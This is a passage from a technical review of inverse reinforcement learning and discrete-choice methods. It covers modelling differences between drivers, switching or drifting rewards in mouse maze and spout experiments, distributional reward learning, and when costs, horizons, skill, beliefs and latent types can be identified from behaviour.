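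With independent errors, the standard deviation of the unexplained acceleration was 0.31 metres per second squared when all cars shared one set of parameters, and about 0.20 in the hierarchical model. It was higher with shared parameters because differences between drivers counted as noise. Fitting one car driver separately reduced the standard deviation for that driver to 0.16, though some of that improvement may be overfitting.

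When the models allowed for correlated errors, the separate and hierarchical fits gave nearly the same headway for that driver, 2.58 and 2.59 seconds. Their estimates of desired speed differed more, at 15.7 and 18.9 metres per second. When the models assumed independent errors, those estimates were 15.6 and 29.6. The recordings contained only stop-and-go traffic, so no driver had a chance to reach a desired speed, and the estimates of it depended heavily on the prior, which was centred on 33.3.

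The prior also affects how much drivers appear to differ. Zhang and Sun set one number, λ, that controls the expected spread between drivers, and a large λ makes the hierarchical model behave almost as if all drivers were the same. With only 20 drivers, a joint fit should be repeated with several values of λ to see how much of the estimated spread comes from the data.

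## Costs that change within a demonstration

Fitting one cost per demonstration assumes that the demonstrator wants the same thing throughout. That is plausible for three seconds of driving, but not for a mouse that spends seven hours in a maze, where it gets thirsty, drinks, tires and goes home. Neuroscientists who want to relate such motives to brain activity have built models in which the cost changes during a demonstration, mostly using data from mice. They use rewards instead of costs, so higher values are better.

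### Switching among a few rewards

The simplest model keeps the K types of a mixture but lets the type change between steps. At step t, a hidden index zₜ specifies the active reward, and the demonstrator follows the softmax policy πₖ for that reward. The next index depends only on the current one, with switching probabilities given by a table Λ, so the indices form a hidden Markov chain. The probability of a trajectory is a sum over all possible index sequences. With three rewards and 500 steps, there are 3⁵⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10²³⁸.

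The forward-backward algorithm avoids listing them. A forward pass computes the joint probability of the actions up to step t and of zₜ = k:

αₜ(k) = πₖ(aₜ | sₜ) × Σⱼ αₜ₋₁(j) Λⱼₖ.

A backward pass computes the probability of the remaining actions if zₜ = k:

βₜ(k) = Σⱼ Λₖⱼ πⱼ(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) βₜ₊₁(j).

The product αₜ(k)βₜ(k), rescaled to sum to one over k, is the probability that reward k was active at step t.

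In the two-option example, suppose a person's cost has a 10 percent chance of switching before each choice, and the person picks option 1 three times and then option 2. After the forward pass, the probability that the second type's cost was active at the fourth choice is 49 percent, because a switch and a slip explain that choice about equally well. The backward pass raises this probability to 87 percent if the next two picks are option 2, and lowers it to 12 percent if they are option 1.

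EM then refits the rewards as it does for a mixture, except that it weights each step separately, by the probability that the reward was active at that step. The new switching probability from j to k is the expected number of moves from j to k divided by the expected number of moves from j to any reward, including j itself.

Nguyen, Low and Jaillet used this scheme in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (2015), with switching probabilities that depend on the demonstrator's state. Their example is a driver on the way to lunch who changes route when a highway toll comes into effect. A mixture with fixed types is the special case where the probability of switching is zero. They can also model the switching probability as a function of state features, which lets them predict switching in places the demonstrations never visit. In a simulated grid where the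 expert sometimes gave up at barriers, they removed every trajectory that passed one of the barriers, and the fitted model still accurately predicted switching at that barrier.

They then fitted two rewards to 59 taxi trips between the same two points in Singapore. One reward penalised distance from the destination, which they interpreted as driving straight there, and the other favoured two roads, which they interpreted as a detour. Drivers tended to keep the detour reward at low speeds and drop it at high speeds. But speed is hard to separate from location. In the trip the paper shows in detail, the taxi was slow on an uphill slip road and switched rewards when it turned off. The switching model gave the trips a higher average likelihood than a mixture did, but that average covers all 59 trips, including those used for fitting, where the switching model has an advantage because it is more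 flexible.

Hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), the method in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, uses one table of switching probabilities for all states and a faster refit. Under a softmax policy,

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = log π(a | s) − log π(b | s),

so the frequencies of the recorded actions give the differences in Q directly, and the rewards follow from linear equations. These equations leave one constant undetermined in each state. Least squares picks a value for it, so the resulting map of rewards is partly a convention.

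Both methods assume that the demonstrator doesn't foresee switches, since each policy is the best one for its reward if that reward lasts forever. Nguyen and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that demonstrators often can't know in advance what will trigger a switch. That is reasonable for an unexpected toll, but less so for thirst, which is easier to anticipate.

### Smooth drift

In 2022, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward drift instead of jump. Their reward at time t is a weighted sum of a few fixed maps,

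rₜ(s) = α₁,ₜ u₁(s) + … + α_K,ₜ u_K(s),

where uₖ(s) is the reward that map k gives to state s. (The α here are weights, not forward probabilities.) Each weight follows a random walk, αₖ,ₜ = αₖ,ₜ₋₁ + noise, and the variance of the noise controls how fast preferences can change. The algorithm alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights. A mouse can therefore want water and rest at once, in any proportion. The weights also absorb the rationality parameter, so if all of them fall together, the mouse may have lost interest in everything or become more erratic, and the model can't distinguish the two.

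Their data come from a 2021 experiment in which two groups of ten mice roamed a dark labyrinth of 127 nodes for seven hours. One group was short of water and could drink at a port at the end of one branch. The other had free access to water beforehand and no port. For the thirsty mice, Ashwood and colleagues found a "water" map and a "home" map. The weight on water started high and fell, and after about six seconds home was more rewarding. For the other group, they found a home map and an "explore" map, which made the entrance unattractive and many other places attractive. In both groups, the model predicted held-out trajectories much better than maximum entropy with a single fixed reward.

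The weights depend on the time since the start of a trajectory and are the same for every trajectory, so the method needs trajectories with a similar time course. Ashwood and colleagues used clustering to select 200 similar trajectories from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) notes that recordings of freely moving animals usually lack such repeated trajectories, and that the method can't handle continuous states and actions.

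### Do mice switch or drift?

HIQL used the same two groups and the same numbers of trajectories. In each group, a model with two rewards scored best on the Bayesian information criterion. The paper calls these rewards "thirsty" and "tired" for the water-restricted mice and "exploring" and "tired" for the others. HIQL predicted held-out behaviour better than the drifting model in both groups, and the paper concludes that a step function describes changes of intention better than a smooth one.

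The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion because the methods differ in other ways. In a simulated grid, HIQL performed better even with a single reward, when neither method allows any change. HIQL also lets each trajectory switch at its own time, whereas the drifting model imposes one schedule on all of them. If ten mice each lose interest in water abruptly, one per second from second 3 to second 12, the share that wants water falls by ten percentage points a second, so a shared schedule has to be gradual even though every mouse switched abruptly. HIQL's own estimates, averaged over trajectories, also show a gradual fall in the "thirsty" intention. A drifting model with a separate schedule for each trajectory would be a fairer comparison.

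The labels also warrant caution. In the group with no water shortage, a mouse in the "exploring" intention was more likely to switch to another intention at the next step than to stay, so exploring lasted under two steps on average, which is short for a motive.

HIQL's other experiment involved nine mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was choosing correctly at least 75 percent of the time, the water moved to the other spout. The state recorded the choices and outcomes of the last three trials, the history length that predicted held-out choices best. The information criterion allowed two or three rewards, and the researchers chose three for biological interpretability:

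| Intention | Typical behaviour | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stay after water, switch after none | 86% |
| Disengaged | Stay after water, choose at random after none | 64% |
| Exploration | Switch sides whatever happened | 56% |

A model with several intentions predicted held-out choices substantially better than a model with one. The "exploration" intention appeared mostly just after the water had moved and lasted a few trials. The intentions are clearly different ways of choosing, but the mice presumably wanted water throughout.

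### Rewards that depend on the recent past

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SWIRL, a method that adds two kinds of memory to the hidden chain. The probability of switching depends on the animal's location, as in Nguyen and colleagues' model, and the reward can depend on the previous location as well as the current one. In a simulated grid where the agent gained nothing by staying at the water, only the version with both additions recovered the true rewards.

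Ke and colleagues also used longer recordings than the earlier studies, 238 trajectories of 500 steps from the thirsty mice, without selecting similar ones. A model with three rewards fitted best, and they interpreted the rewards as seeking water, going home and exploring. Both additions improved held-out likelihood. In the full model, visits to the port mostly came at the end of a water-seeking stretch. Simpler versions switched rapidly between rewards, and some of their water-seeking stretches included no visit to the port. The algorithm had no information about the port's location, so the full model's result is good evidence that the stretches correspond to something real.

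Their second dataset recorded mice in an empty arena as sequences of short behaviours such as sniffing, grooming and pausing. The state is the current behaviour and the action is the next one. The best version had five rewards. The ones that dominated late in the recordings favoured pausing, which matches an earlier finding that the mice slow down over time. Taking the previous behaviour into account made predictions worse here, perhaps because the researchers had merged repeated behaviours, which distorted the time between steps.

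Explaining a mouse's pauses by a "reward for pausing" adds little to the observation that it pauses. If the reward can depend on both state and action, setting r(s, a) = log π(a | s) reproduces any policy π exactly, since every state then has value zero. Better evidence for a learned reward has to come from something other than the behaviour. The recordings include dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. Its correlations with the five learned rewards were 0.48, 0.40, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.04, so two of the rewards have moderate support and one has almost none.

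### A recurrent network in place of the chain

A Markov chain doesn't track how long a mouse has been searching or how often it has failed. Adding earlier locations to the state helps, but two locations in a 127-node maze already make 127² = 16,129 states. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the chain with a small recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the trajectory from step to step. At each step the network outputs a weight fₖ for every reward, and the probability that reward k is active is proportional to fₖ × πₖ(a | s). There is no backward pass, and the refits work as in HIQL.

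The first test of the model PRISM used a simulated expert with a hidden frustration counter. Each barrier raised the counter by one, and the expert's chance of giving up was 15 percent times the count, up to 90 percent. PRISM had the highest held-out likelihood, with HIQL close behind. PRISM's error in the value of states was 5.60 for the "abandon" reward, compared with 6.12 for HIQL. For the "goal" reward, PRISM's error was 2.40 and HIQL's was 2.51, but a method with only one reward had a lower error, 2.06.

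On the 238 labyrinth trajectories, PRISM found the same three motives as SWIRL. Its held-out log-likelihood was −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL and −0.87 for a single reward. These correspond to typical probabilities of 52, 48 and 42 percent for the mouse's next move. PRISM's lead over the best SWIRL model may be smaller, because the SWIRL version in this comparison used only one earlier location, and Ke and colleagues had found that using two or three improves prediction.

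A more serious problem is that the network's input at each step includes the current action, which the policies are supposed to predict. Suppose a mouse turns left or right by the toss of a coin, so that no forecast can beat 50 percent. One reward's policy turns left 90 percent of the time, and the other's turns right 90 percent of the time. A network that has the action as input can put all its weight on the reward whose policy favors that turn, so every turn appears to have had a 90 percent probability. In the labyrinth, a penalty on rapid changes in the weights limits this effect but may not remove it. Part of PRISM's improvement may therefore come from having the action as input rather than from predicting it. Restricting the network to earlier actions would show how much of the improvement remains.

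The same problem could explain why the likelihood kept rising as Sheng and colleagues added rewards. On recordings of people operating a robot arm, where they set the penalty to zero, the likelihood rose from −2.52 with one reward to −0.82 with six and had not levelled off. They chose to display four rewards, which matched approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. These segments are recognisable and consistent across objects, so PRISM is useful for dividing up recordings even if its likelihoods are inflated.

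### Rewards that are random at every step

In the switching and drifting models, the reward at a given moment is a fixed number for each state and action. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the reward as a random draw. Its method, DistIRL, learns a distribution q(r | s, a), for example a Gaussian whose mean and variance come from a neural network. The demonstrator acts before the reward is drawn, unlike the person in an economist's model, who sees the taste shocks before choosing, so this randomness affects behaviour only if the demonstrator cares about risk.

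Ordinary methods look for a reward under which the expert's average return, or total discounted reward, is at least as high as the learner's. DistIRL compares the whole distributions. A return X first-order stochastically dominates Y if, for every threshold z, X is no more likely than Y to fall at or below z:

F_X(z) ≤ F_Y(z) for all z.

Equivalently, anyone who prefers more to less would choose X, whatever their attitude to risk. DistIRL measures how far the expert's return E falls short of dominating the learner's return L by

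∫ max(F_E(z) − F_L(z), 0) dz = ∫ max(q_L(v) − q_E(v), 0) dv,

where q(v) is the return at quantile v, with v running from 0 to 1.

Suppose the expert's return is always 1, while the learner's is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Their average returns are equal, so a method that matches averages would correct nothing. But in the upper half of the quantiles, the learner's return exceeds the expert's by 1, so the violation is 0.5. DistIRL adjusts the reward distribution to reduce the violation, with a penalty for departing from a prior, and adjusts the learner's policy to increase it.

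The exact policy step would require knowing at which quantiles the learner is ahead. DistIRL instead uses a fixed risk measure, usually conditional value at risk at 5 percent, which is the average of the worst 5 percent of returns. This is an approximation because a policy can score better on one such measure without dominating, although dominance does imply a better score on all of them.

The risk measure also makes variance learnable, because a risk-neutral expert's demonstrations would give no information about it. In a simulated grid with two goals, one reliable and one with a reward of mean 1 and variance 1, a risk-averse expert chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. DistIRL recovered both goals and the higher variance of the second.

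Even when the demonstrator's attitude to risk is known, many reward distributions fit the demonstrations. For a Gaussian reward, the average of the worst 5 percent is the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations. On a single draw, a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 has the same value, −1.06, as one with mean 3.06 and standard deviation 2, or a certain loss of 1.06. If behaviour revealed only that value, using a standard normal prior would give a mean of about 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. The paper states that DistIRL recovers a reward distribution compatible with its prior and other assumptions, not a unique true one.

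For control tasks, the researchers trained simulated robots to avoid rare penalties. For instance, the "half-cheetah" had a 10 percent chance of losing 70 points at each step it ran above a speed limit. Each method learned from ten demonstrations, without further practice in the simulator.

| | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3540 | 892 | 1478 |
| DistIRL | 3469 | 886 | 1526 |
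| Copying the expert's actions | 2828 | 346 | 1321 |
| ValueDICE, which matches averages | 1259 | 260 | 798 |

DistIRL came close to the expert in all three tasks. The experts had learned with the same type of risk measure that DistIRL assumes, which favours DistIRL. According to an appendix, other measures also work if they are close enough to the expert's real attitude to risk. In a further test on the half-cheetah, matching averages instead of using the dominance criterion removed most of the benefit even when the reward remained random, so the criterion matters.

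The neural test used the recordings of mice in an empty arena. DistIRL's average rewards had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine levels, so they accounted for roughly 9 percent of the variance. With a skewed reward distribution, DistIRL also matched the shape of the dopamine distributions more closely than a Bayesian method did. This is suggestive, but the dopamine distributions often had several peaks, which the skewed family can't represent.

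Ke and colleagues had explained 159 sequences from the same experiment with five non-random rewards and switches between them. Independent draws of the reward, like independent taste shocks, don't readily explain a lasting change. The mice's gradual shift towards pausing is therefore better explained by rewards that change over time, although these could also be partly random.

### A new goal or a missing variable

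A demonstrator with a constant liking for water can seem to change goals when its thirst is hidden, just as one driver can look like two when an appointment is hidden. Any switching model can be rewritten with a single fixed reward, r((s, z), a) = r_z(s, a), by treating the pair (s, z) as the state. Nguyen and colleagues rejected this description for demonstrators who can't foresee a switch.

Behaviour can reveal whether the demonstrator plans for the change. The labyrinth's port gave water at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that wanted only water and had some sense of the delay would drink, wander off and return when the port was ready. A model without a timer can only represent the departure as a new goal, such as exploring. SWIRL's memory of the previous location covers the moment after drinking, but not the rest of the wait. Its "explore" reward was also fairly high for a mouse arriving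 at the port (0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1), which fits the idea that some of the apparent exploring is waiting for water.

One could test this by adding the number of whole seconds since the last drink, capped at 90, to the state. That makes 127 × 91 = 11,557 states, fewer than if the state included the previous location. If a single reward on this larger state predicted held-out movements as well as three switching rewards did, most of the apparent goal changes would be reactions to the timer. If separate rewards still improved the predictions, thirst, fatigue and curiosity would remain possible explanations.

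In the two-spout task, the missing variable is likely the mouse's belief about where the water is. A mouse that has noticed a change might try the other side to find out more, and the model would label this a new intention. The state includes only the past three trials, so it can't represent a belief built up over twenty trials. PRISM deliberately leaves its simulated frustration counter out of the state. In the robot recordings, the missing variable could be whether the gripper holds an object, which would explain the change from grasping to carrying under a single goal of moving the object.

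When the variable is a bodily state such as thirst, an experimenter can change it directly. If thirst drives the switch, giving a thirsty mouse water away from the port should end its search at once. A chain whose switching probabilities depend only on the previous reward and the location does not predict this effect.

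## When differences in behaviour are differences in cost

Hidden thirst can make a mouse seem to have changed its goal, and differences between people can mislead in the same way. Two drivers who act differently in the same traffic may want different things, or they may differ in care, foresight, skill or expectations. Even drivers who behave identically can be assigned different costs, because a person's behaviour always fits more than one cost function.

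### What one person's choices determine

Take a very favourable case. An observer knows a driver's policy π exactly, knows how actions change the state, knows the discount factor γ, and is right that the driver follows the maximum-causal-entropy model with β = 1. Two costs c₁ and c₂ then produce the same policy if and only if some function Φ of the state satisfies

c₂(s, a) = c₁(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

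for every state s and action a, where s′ is the next state. Φ is called a potential. Kang traces the result to work on discrete choice by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the version for entropy-regularized decision problems.

The proof uses the fact that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the Q values of the actions in a state. So if two costs give the same policy, their Q values differ only by an amount Φ(s) that is the same for every action, and their state values V differ by that amount too. Substituting this into Q(s, a) = −c(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] gives the formula. The same steps in reverse show that every Φ leaves the policy unchanged.

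In a two-state example, a driver is either near the car in front or far from it, and at each step chooses where to be next. With γ = 0.9, the driver chooses "near" 29 percent of the time under all three costs in the table, whatever the current state.

| | Cost A | Cost B | −log π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, stay near | 1 | 0.7 | 1.24 |
| Near, drop back | 1 | −2 | 0.34 |
| Far, close up | 0 | 2.7 | 1.24 |
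| Far, stay far | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |

Under cost A the driver dislikes being near, while under cost B the driver enjoys dropping back and hates closing up. B comes from A by setting Φ to −3 for near and 0 for far. A round trip from far to near and back costs the same under both: 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under A, and 2.7 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.9 under B. The last column is the cost that reproduces any policy, as in the example of the pausing mice. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) build their method on this cost in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

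Because of this freedom, estimated costs can differ between people whose true costs are the same. Suppose an analyst fits an unrestricted cost to each of a hundred drivers who all have cost A, and random starting values give the fits different potentials for "near", with a standard deviation of 1. The estimated costs of dropping back and closing up then have standard deviations of 1 and 0.9, and their correlation is −1. A copula fitted to these estimates would show perfect negative dependence between the two preferences, even though all the drivers have the same preferences.

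Restricting the form of the cost can remove the problem. If the cost in the example may depend only on the state, it is determined up to an added constant, and the analyst correctly recovers that near costs 1 more than far. Kang notes that this works only for some transition functions. A weighted sum of a few features usually restricts the cost enough as well, as long as the driver faces varied trade-offs. But the restriction is an assumption about people, and under it the analyst would mistake a driver whose true cost was B for one who dislikes being near.

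*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to continuous states and actions and identifies a second source of ambiguity, the state-action pairs that the demonstrator never visits. For example, recordings of driving made only in summer do not constrain the cost of driving on ice at all.

### Choosing a normalization

Economists usually pick one cost from the family by fixing the cost of an "anchor" action in each state. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, which Kang describes, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost the model takes as given. If the anchor aₛ costs zero, then

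V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(aₛ | s),

where the expectation assumes that the person takes the anchor action. This equation has only one solution for V, and the costs of all the other actions follow from it.

In the example, anchoring on "far" gives a cost of 0.9 for choosing near and 0 for choosing far, while anchoring on "near" gives 0 for choosing near and −0.9 for choosing far. If one research group anchored on "far" for younger drivers and another anchored on "near" for older drivers, the younger drivers would seem to dislike closeness and the older drivers to enjoy distance, even though the younger and older drivers behaved identically.

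A shared anchor prevents this mistake but can hide real differences, since people with true costs A and B would receive the same fitted cost. If two exact costs differ under the same normalization, the behaviour must differ too, but people with equal normalized costs may still have different preferences. Van der Laan and colleagues generalize the anchor by fixing the average reward in each state under a reference policy. They suggest using knowledge of the subject to choose the anchor, for example by giving an outside option a reward of zero.

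### Careless people and weak preferences

Even a perfect normalization of the potential does not determine the scale of the costs, because the softmax model depends only on the product βθ. A driver who cares a lot about comfort and gap but chooses carelessly, with θ = (2, 4) and β = 0.5, behaves exactly like a careful driver with milder preferences, θ = (1, 2) and β = 1, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish them.

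The data do determine the direction of θ. If people share the same θ and differ only in β, their fitted weights lie on one ray from the origin, apart from estimation error. Drivers with weights (0.5, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 4) could have the same priorities and different levels of care. A driver with weights (2, 1) could not share those priorities, because no positive β turns (1, 2) into (2, 1). So differences in direction are much better evidence of different costs than differences in length are.

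A simpler test is to check whether two people's most frequent choices differ. This works for a single choice, because changing β never changes which option is most probable, but it can fail for a sequence of choices. Suppose one turn leads to a road worth 1, and another leads to a junction with three exits, each worth 0.5. In the maximum-causal-entropy model, the junction is worth 0.5 + (log 3)/β, which is 1.60 for β = 1 and 0.61 for β = 10. The careless driver (β = 1) therefore usually heads for the junction and the careful one (β = 10) for the road, although they have the same costs.

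### How far ahead people look

Someone who doesn't look far ahead can seem not to care about later costs and rewards. Suppose two people can each choose between a prize of 1 now and a prize of 3 in five steps. The later prize is worth 1.77 now to someone with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, but only 0.50 to someone with γ = 0.7. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.9 for both would conclude that the person who takes the small prize values the large one at less than 1.7.

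Ozkan and Ma estimate planning horizons and costs together in *Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model*. They cut a single driver's simulator runs into 12-second segments, then divide each segment into pieces of 2, 3 or 4 seconds. They fit a set of weights for each of these candidate horizons and keep the horizon with the smallest final gradient, meaning the smallest mismatch between predicted and recorded features. Each horizon's probability is the frequency with which it is selected, and a t-copula describes the weights. The mix of horizons differed between traffic scenarios, which Ozkan and Ma attribute to cognitive resources that vary over time.

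Another possible explanation is the selection rule. Every piece starts from the driver's recorded position, speed and acceleration, so a 2-second horizon resets the prediction to the recorded data six times per segment, compared with three times for a 4-second horizon. The rule may therefore select short horizons wherever the driving is irregular, regardless of how far ahead the driver was looking.

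On test runs, the average errors were 1.28 metres per second for speed and 0.51 metres per second squared for acceleration, about a tenth lower than in Ozkan and colleagues' earlier study. But the segments and feature scaling had also changed, and the weights varied in both models. Testing a model with one cost function and three horizons would show how much of the apparent variation in cost the horizon could explain.

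Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, instead assume that all experts share one reward and differ only in their discount factors. One of their examples is weaning patients off ventilators, where a more aggressive team gives more weight to immediate changes in the patient. Cao and colleagues had proved that, under a condition on the transitions, an analyst who knows the discount factors can recover the reward up to a constant from two experts who share it but have different discount factors. Yao and colleagues find that if the analyst uses the wrong factors under the same condition, either no reward reproduces all the policies, or exactly one does (up to a constant) and it may be the wrong one.

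Additional experts help because each one adds an equation for every state and action, but only one unknown, a value, for every state. In a small task with two experts, some reward fit perfectly under every pair of discount factors that Yao and colleagues tried, and about 40 percent of those rewards transferred badly to new tasks. With three experts, a reward fit only under the true discount factors in all three of their test tasks. These checks used the experts' exact policies. With estimated policies, more combinations of discount factors would fit within the margin of error.

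The result also depends on the experts sharing a reward. If their rewards can differ, an analyst can't infer anything about the horizon from behaviour in a single environment. Under the cost −log π, every state has value zero, so the future has no influence at any discount factor. A model that gives each expert an unrestricted cost can therefore fit any difference in foresight as a difference in cost, which the analyst will interpret as a difference in preferences.

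### Skill

A low β describes only one way of being bad at a task. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu et al., 2026) describes two earlier methods that estimate each demonstrator's skill. ILEED assumes that unskilled people pick actions uniformly at random, and lets a person's skill depend on the state. VILD assumes that people have an optimal action in mind but carry out a corrupted version of it.

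The choice of error model changes the estimated costs. Suppose three options cost 0, 1 and 5. With β = 1, the softmax model predicts that people choose them 73, 27 and 0.5 percent of the time. Someone with the same costs who always aims for the best option, but sometimes slips and picks at random, might also choose it 73 percent of the time and the others 14 percent each. Fitting the softmax model to this second person's choices gives costs of 0, 1.67 and 1.67, so the slips make the worst option look no worse than the middle one.

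Pan and colleagues' own method assumes that all demonstrators share a pool of good behaviour and a pool of bad behaviour. Demonstrator i draws from the good pool with probability αᵢ. A classifier is trained to predict which demonstrator produced each recorded state and action. The method uses these predictions and the current estimates of α to compute the probability that each action came from the good pool, then uses those probabilities to update the estimates. On simulated control tasks, it did about as well as methods trained only on the optimal demonstrations, even when every α was between 0.05 and 0.15.

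The recordings don't show which pool is the good one, so an expert has to judge at least one example. The difference between people counts as a difference in skill only because of that judgment. The same two-pool model would also fit drivers who differ in how often they drive for comfort rather than speed, even though none of them lacks skill.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* has the analyst set a limit ε on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible one, so it needs no model of mistakes. The method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Adding a demonstrator can't enlarge this set, and is certain to shrink it if the new demonstrator's ε is smaller than the share of time they spend on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, divided by the number of pairs that earlier demonstrators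 did visit. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the new one spends 20 percent of the time elsewhere, ε has to be below 0.004, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs sum to one.

A constant reward makes everybody optimal, so some reward always satisfies all the limits. A test that inferred different tastes from the lack of such a reward would first have to exclude constant and nearly constant rewards, and its result would depend on which rewards the analyst counted as nearly constant.

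Assumptions about the expert's skill can affect the inferred costs as much as the data do. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) lists the rewards that the same demonstrations allow under different assumptions about the expert. Suppose someone picks option 1 88 percent of the time. If they are optimal, the two options must cost the same, since otherwise they would always pick the cheaper one. Under the softmax model with β = 1, option 2 costs 2 more than option 1. If the analyst assumes only that the person's average cost is within 0.3 of the lowest possible, option 2 could cost anything from 0.34 less to 2.5 more.

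### Beliefs

People act on what they expect to happen, and an observer usually can't see those expectations. Rawat and Rust describe the aim of structural estimation as recovering the reward, the discount factor and the believed transition probabilities from a policy. All three enter the values Q, so a change in one can look like a change in another.

In the earlier overtaking example, waiting costs 2, and overtaking costs 0 if a gap stays open and 6 if it closes. A driver who thinks both outcomes are equally likely usually waits. A driver who puts the chance of the gap closing at 20 percent expects overtaking to cost 1.2 and, with β = 1, overtakes 69 percent of the time. If the analyst assumes that both drivers think the odds are even, the second driver appears to assign a cost of only 2.4 to overtaking when the gap closes, and the analyst mistakes that driver's optimism for a tolerance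 of danger.

Analysts often estimate the transition probabilities from recorded outcomes and assume that people know them. If the cost is unrestricted, choices in one environment can't test this assumption, because a cost of −log π reproduces those choices whatever the person's beliefs or discount factor. To test it, an analyst could ask drivers how often gaps close, or tell them the true frequency and record them again. If the drivers' choices are more alike afterwards, differing beliefs explained at least part of the original difference in behaviour.

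### When data can recover the types

Suppose that people fall into a few types. Economists have worked out when the choices of many people are enough to determine each type's share and behaviour, without assuming any particular form for the costs. This depends mainly on how many choices each person makes and how much the situation varies from one choice to the next.

Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, explain Hall and Zhou's basic argument by counting. With two types, two options and T choices per person, there are 2T + 1 unknowns: the share of one type, and each type's probability of picking option 1 on each occasion. The data provide the probability of every possible sequence of choices, which gives 2ᵀ − 1 independent numbers. Two choices per person give only 3 numbers for 5 unknowns, but three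 choices give 7 numbers for 7 unknowns, which Hall and Zhou proved is enough for two types.

Varying the state gives many more equations, because each sequence of states has its own set of choice probabilities. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, show that three periods can then be enough to identify more than two types. The state must take at least as many values as there are types, and the types must differ enough in how they respond to it. For five types of driver, one would need to record each person in at least three merges, with at least five gap sizes in the data. Varying the gap would not help if a smaller gap had the same effect on every type.

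The three-period result assumes that a choice depends on the current state and not directly on the previous choice. It also assumes that the state changes in the same way for every type and can move from any value to any other. If the previous choice does affect the current one directly, as it would for a driver with habits, Kasahara and Shimotsu require six periods. They look at people who were in the same state in periods 1, 3 and 5. For people of one type, what happened in periods 2, 4 and 6 is then independent, so the three-choice argument applies again.

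Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification Of Mixtures Of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, found a gap in the six-period argument. It recovers the types separately for each state and numbers them arbitrarily each time. Type 1 among people near the car in front might be type 2 among those far from it, so the analyst can't assemble a complete policy for either type. Higgins and Jochmans match the numbering by following paths from one state to another, and they prove that four periods are enough under three conditions:

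- From any given state, no type's probabilities for what comes next are a weighted combination of the other types' probabilities. A type that behaves exactly like the average of two others breaks this condition.
- For each state, the types differ in how probable some route back to that state is.
- Every type can travel between one particular state and each of the others, in at least one direction.

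The maximum number of types depends on r, the number of state-action combinations that can be observed in a period. Four periods allow up to r types, and six allow up to r². In the two-state driving example, r is 4, so the limits are 4 and 16 types.

All these theorems recover types of behaviour, but each type's cost is still determined only up to its own potential and scale. Kasahara and Shimotsu wrote in 2006 that their results can reduce the ambiguity of a model with types to that of a model without them. The types may differ in horizon, skill or belief rather than cost.

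To estimate the types, Arcidiacono and Miller (2011) combined expectation-maximization with Hotz and Miller's shortcut of estimating the choice probabilities first. Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, save more time by running only a few steps of the remaining calculation in each round. They prove that running so few steps doesn't change the final estimates when rewards are linear in the weights and values are computed in certain ways.

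The method was applied to household purchases of cola, with up to ten types in each of three income groups. Fitting ten types took about five minutes. A model without types understated households' price sensitivity by up to 85 percent, and the compensation they would need for a soda tax by up to 90 percent.

Lasting differences between households clearly matter for these predictions, but their source is less certain. The model gives all households the same discount factor and beliefs, so differences in patience would show up as differences in taste. Habit is another possible source, because a household that buys the same cola every week may have a stable preference or may be repeating its last purchase. Chen and colleagues point out that a temporary price cut can have lasting effects on people with habits, but not on people who differ only in stable tastes.

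### Checks an analyst can run

The most basic check is to record each person several times in varied situations and track who made which choice. The theorems require at least three or four choices per person, but they assume an unlimited number of people. Also, three choices are enough to identify two types only if there are exactly two. In the earlier repeated-choice example, three choices could not distinguish two types from a smooth spread.

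Another check is to change the environment. In the near-and-far example, suppose other cars now cut in, so that trying to be far succeeds only half the time. Drivers with cost A and drivers with cost B both chose "far" 71 percent of the time before, but now a driver with cost A will choose it 61 percent of the time and a driver with cost B 86 percent. Around 40 recorded choices would typically give odds of a thousand to one in favour of the right cost. Drivers first need to learn how often trying to be far now succeeds, or their old beliefs will distort the result.

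*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that two environments determine a reward up to a constant exactly when adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same in both. The theorem assumes that the experts in the two environments share a reward. An analyst comparing people doesn't know whether they do, so the same person has to appear in both environments.

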